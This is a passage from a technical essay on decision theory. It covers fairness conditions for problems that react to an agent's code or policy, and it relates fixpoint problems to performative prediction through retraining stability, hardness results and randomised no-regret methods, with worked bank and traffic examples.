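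Without such a condition, no theory could do well everywhere, because there could always be a world that punishes agents for following it. The condition also answers the complaint that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality, since the predictor pays anyone who would take one box, for whatever reason, including people who flip a switch in their head marked "one box".

Bell and colleagues build a version of the condition into their decision problems, where outcomes depend on the state, the action and the agent's policy. In *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) study environments that simulate the agent and respond to what it would do in other situations. They propose measuring how well agents reflect on themselves by testing them on many such environments. An environment that uses only the simulated behaviour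 is still fair, whatever its rules, because two agents with the same policy would behave the same way in the simulation.

Kosoy and Appel's loss depends on both the agent's code and its policy. This may be a violation, depending on how the loss uses the code.

Some environments react to a program's source code. For example, a border post might turn away any program whose code contains the letter q. Two programs with the same policy can then get different outcomes, and renaming a variable can improve a program's outcome. This breaks the fairness condition, as does Orseau and Ring's environment that gives one particular agent nothing. Soares's box with the thermometer also breaks it, though the box reacts to heat rather than to the code.

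An agent's preferences can also refer to its own code, because fairness restricts only how the world responds to agents. Two people who buy lottery tickets in exactly the same way may each hope that their own ticket wins. The same draw can then be good for one and bad for the other, even though the lottery treats them both fairly. Similarly, if an agent wants its own happiness, its loss can change with its code even if every event in the world stays the same.

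We can test whether a problem is fair by replacing the program in the machine with another that has the same policy and judging both outcomes by the same goal. If the outcome changes, the problem is unfair.

The lamp beside Alice passes this test. If someone replaced c₁ in the machine with c₂, the lamp would still turn on. The two codes had different losses because of the agent's ignorance of mathematics, not because the world was unfair.

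But fairness doesn't guarantee a fixpoint. Suppose the code affects the loss only through the policy it carries out, so that L(c, π) = M(p(c), π) for some function M. The fixpoint condition then requires that no policy does better than p(c) when the first input to M is held at p(c), which is Jeffrey's condition applied to policies. A loss that penalizes a program for matching its own actual behaviour has this form, and no deterministic program that acts can meet the fixpoint condition under such a loss.

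A loss that does depend on the text can be easier to satisfy, because if one code for a policy fails the condition, another code for the same policy may meet it. This happened when the best action depended on whether the text had an odd number of characters. Ruling out every dependence on the text would therefore remove some solutions along with some of the problems.

### Predictions that change what they predict

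Performative prediction, where a model changes the data on which it is judged, is the closest mathematical analogue of the fixpoint problem. Its loss also takes two inputs, the model that people respond to and the model being evaluated. A stable model is the best model for the data it produces, while an optimal model need only do at least as well on its own data as other models do on theirs. According to *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026), stable models correspond to Nash equilibria and optimal models to Stackelberg equilibria, in which one player commits first, knowing how the others will respond. An agent that takes one box in Newcomb's problem acts like the player who commits first.

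*Performative Prediction* proves that repeated retraining leads to a single stable model if the response to the model is weak enough. The exact condition is

εβ/γ < 1.

Here ε measures how far the data move when the model changes, β how quickly the slope of the loss can change, and γ how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum. For the squared error of a single prediction, β and γ are equal, so the condition is ε < 1. In the earlier bank example, raising the prediction by one percentage point raised the default rate by half a point, so each round of retraining halved the distance to the stable prediction.

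A stable model can exist even when retraining doesn't find it. Suppose a traffic app predicts the share θ of drivers who will use a bridge, and drivers avoid predicted crowds, so the actual share is 1 − θ. A prediction of 1/2 is stable, but an app that starts at 0 and then always predicts the last actual share will alternate between 0 and 1. *Performative Prediction* shows that a stable model exists whenever the loss is convex and continuous, the possible models form a compact, convex set, and ε is finite.

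The result fails if drivers react abruptly. If they all stay away when the prediction is at least 1/2 and all turn up when it is lower, no prediction is stable, for the same reason that neither city is ratifiable in Death in Damascus. An optimal prediction still exists, namely 1/2, which has a squared error of 1/4.

Stability says little about quality when responses are strong. The best-known reassurance, also from *Performative Prediction*, is that stable and optimal models are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L measures how fast the loss can change with the data. For the bank this comes to 1, which is no help because predictions only range from 0 to 1. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that retraining can even lead to the model with the highest loss. The bank provides an example if the default rate is 0.1 + 0.8θ:

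| Predicted default rate | Actual default rate | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.10 |

The only stable prediction is 0.5, and retraining leads there from any starting point. It is also the worst possible prediction by this measure. Predicting that everyone will default is more accurate, because the resulting high interest rates make nearly everyone default.

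Anagnostides and colleagues proved that when the condition for retraining fails, even with εβ/γ only slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, for which no one expects a fast general method. They use a loss for which the best response to the data z is the model z. If deploying model x produces the data g(x), then x is stable exactly when g(x) = x. Choosing g appropriately can therefore turn a very wide range of fixpoint problems into a search for a stable model. This hardness doesn't affect whether a perfect agent exists, since Kosoy and Appel allow unlimited computing time, but it suggests that even smooth versions of the problem may be impractical to solve.

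Randomising avoids both the cases with no solution and the hardness. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* considers no-regret learning methods, whose average loss ends up no higher than that of the best fixed model in hindsight. Running such a method for many rounds and then picking one of its past models at random gives a mixture that is approximately stable, however people respond.

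This works even for the drivers who react abruptly. Suppose the app predicts the average of all past results. Starting from 0, it predicts 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5 and so on, approaching 1/2. The bridge is full on about half the days and empty on the rest. After 1,000 days, the theorem guarantees that no fixed prediction would beat the mixture by more than about 0.008 on average on the data the mixture produces.

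The theorem doesn't help with deterministic lookup tables, because it relies on predictions between 0 and 1 and a table with one entry has only two possible actions. If the loss is 1 whenever the action matches the table's own entry, every table in the sequence has a loss of 1. Some fixed action would have had an average loss of at most 1/2 over the same sequence. No deterministic method can avoid regret in that setting, so the mixture isn't stable either.

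Another difference from programs is that each of these models is a list of numbers, so one can measure how far apart two models are and require that similar models produce similar data. Two programs that differ by one character may have completely different losses, so ε has no useful meaning for them. But a program, unlike a list of numbers, can read its own text, so Kleene's theorem may still provide an exact solution.
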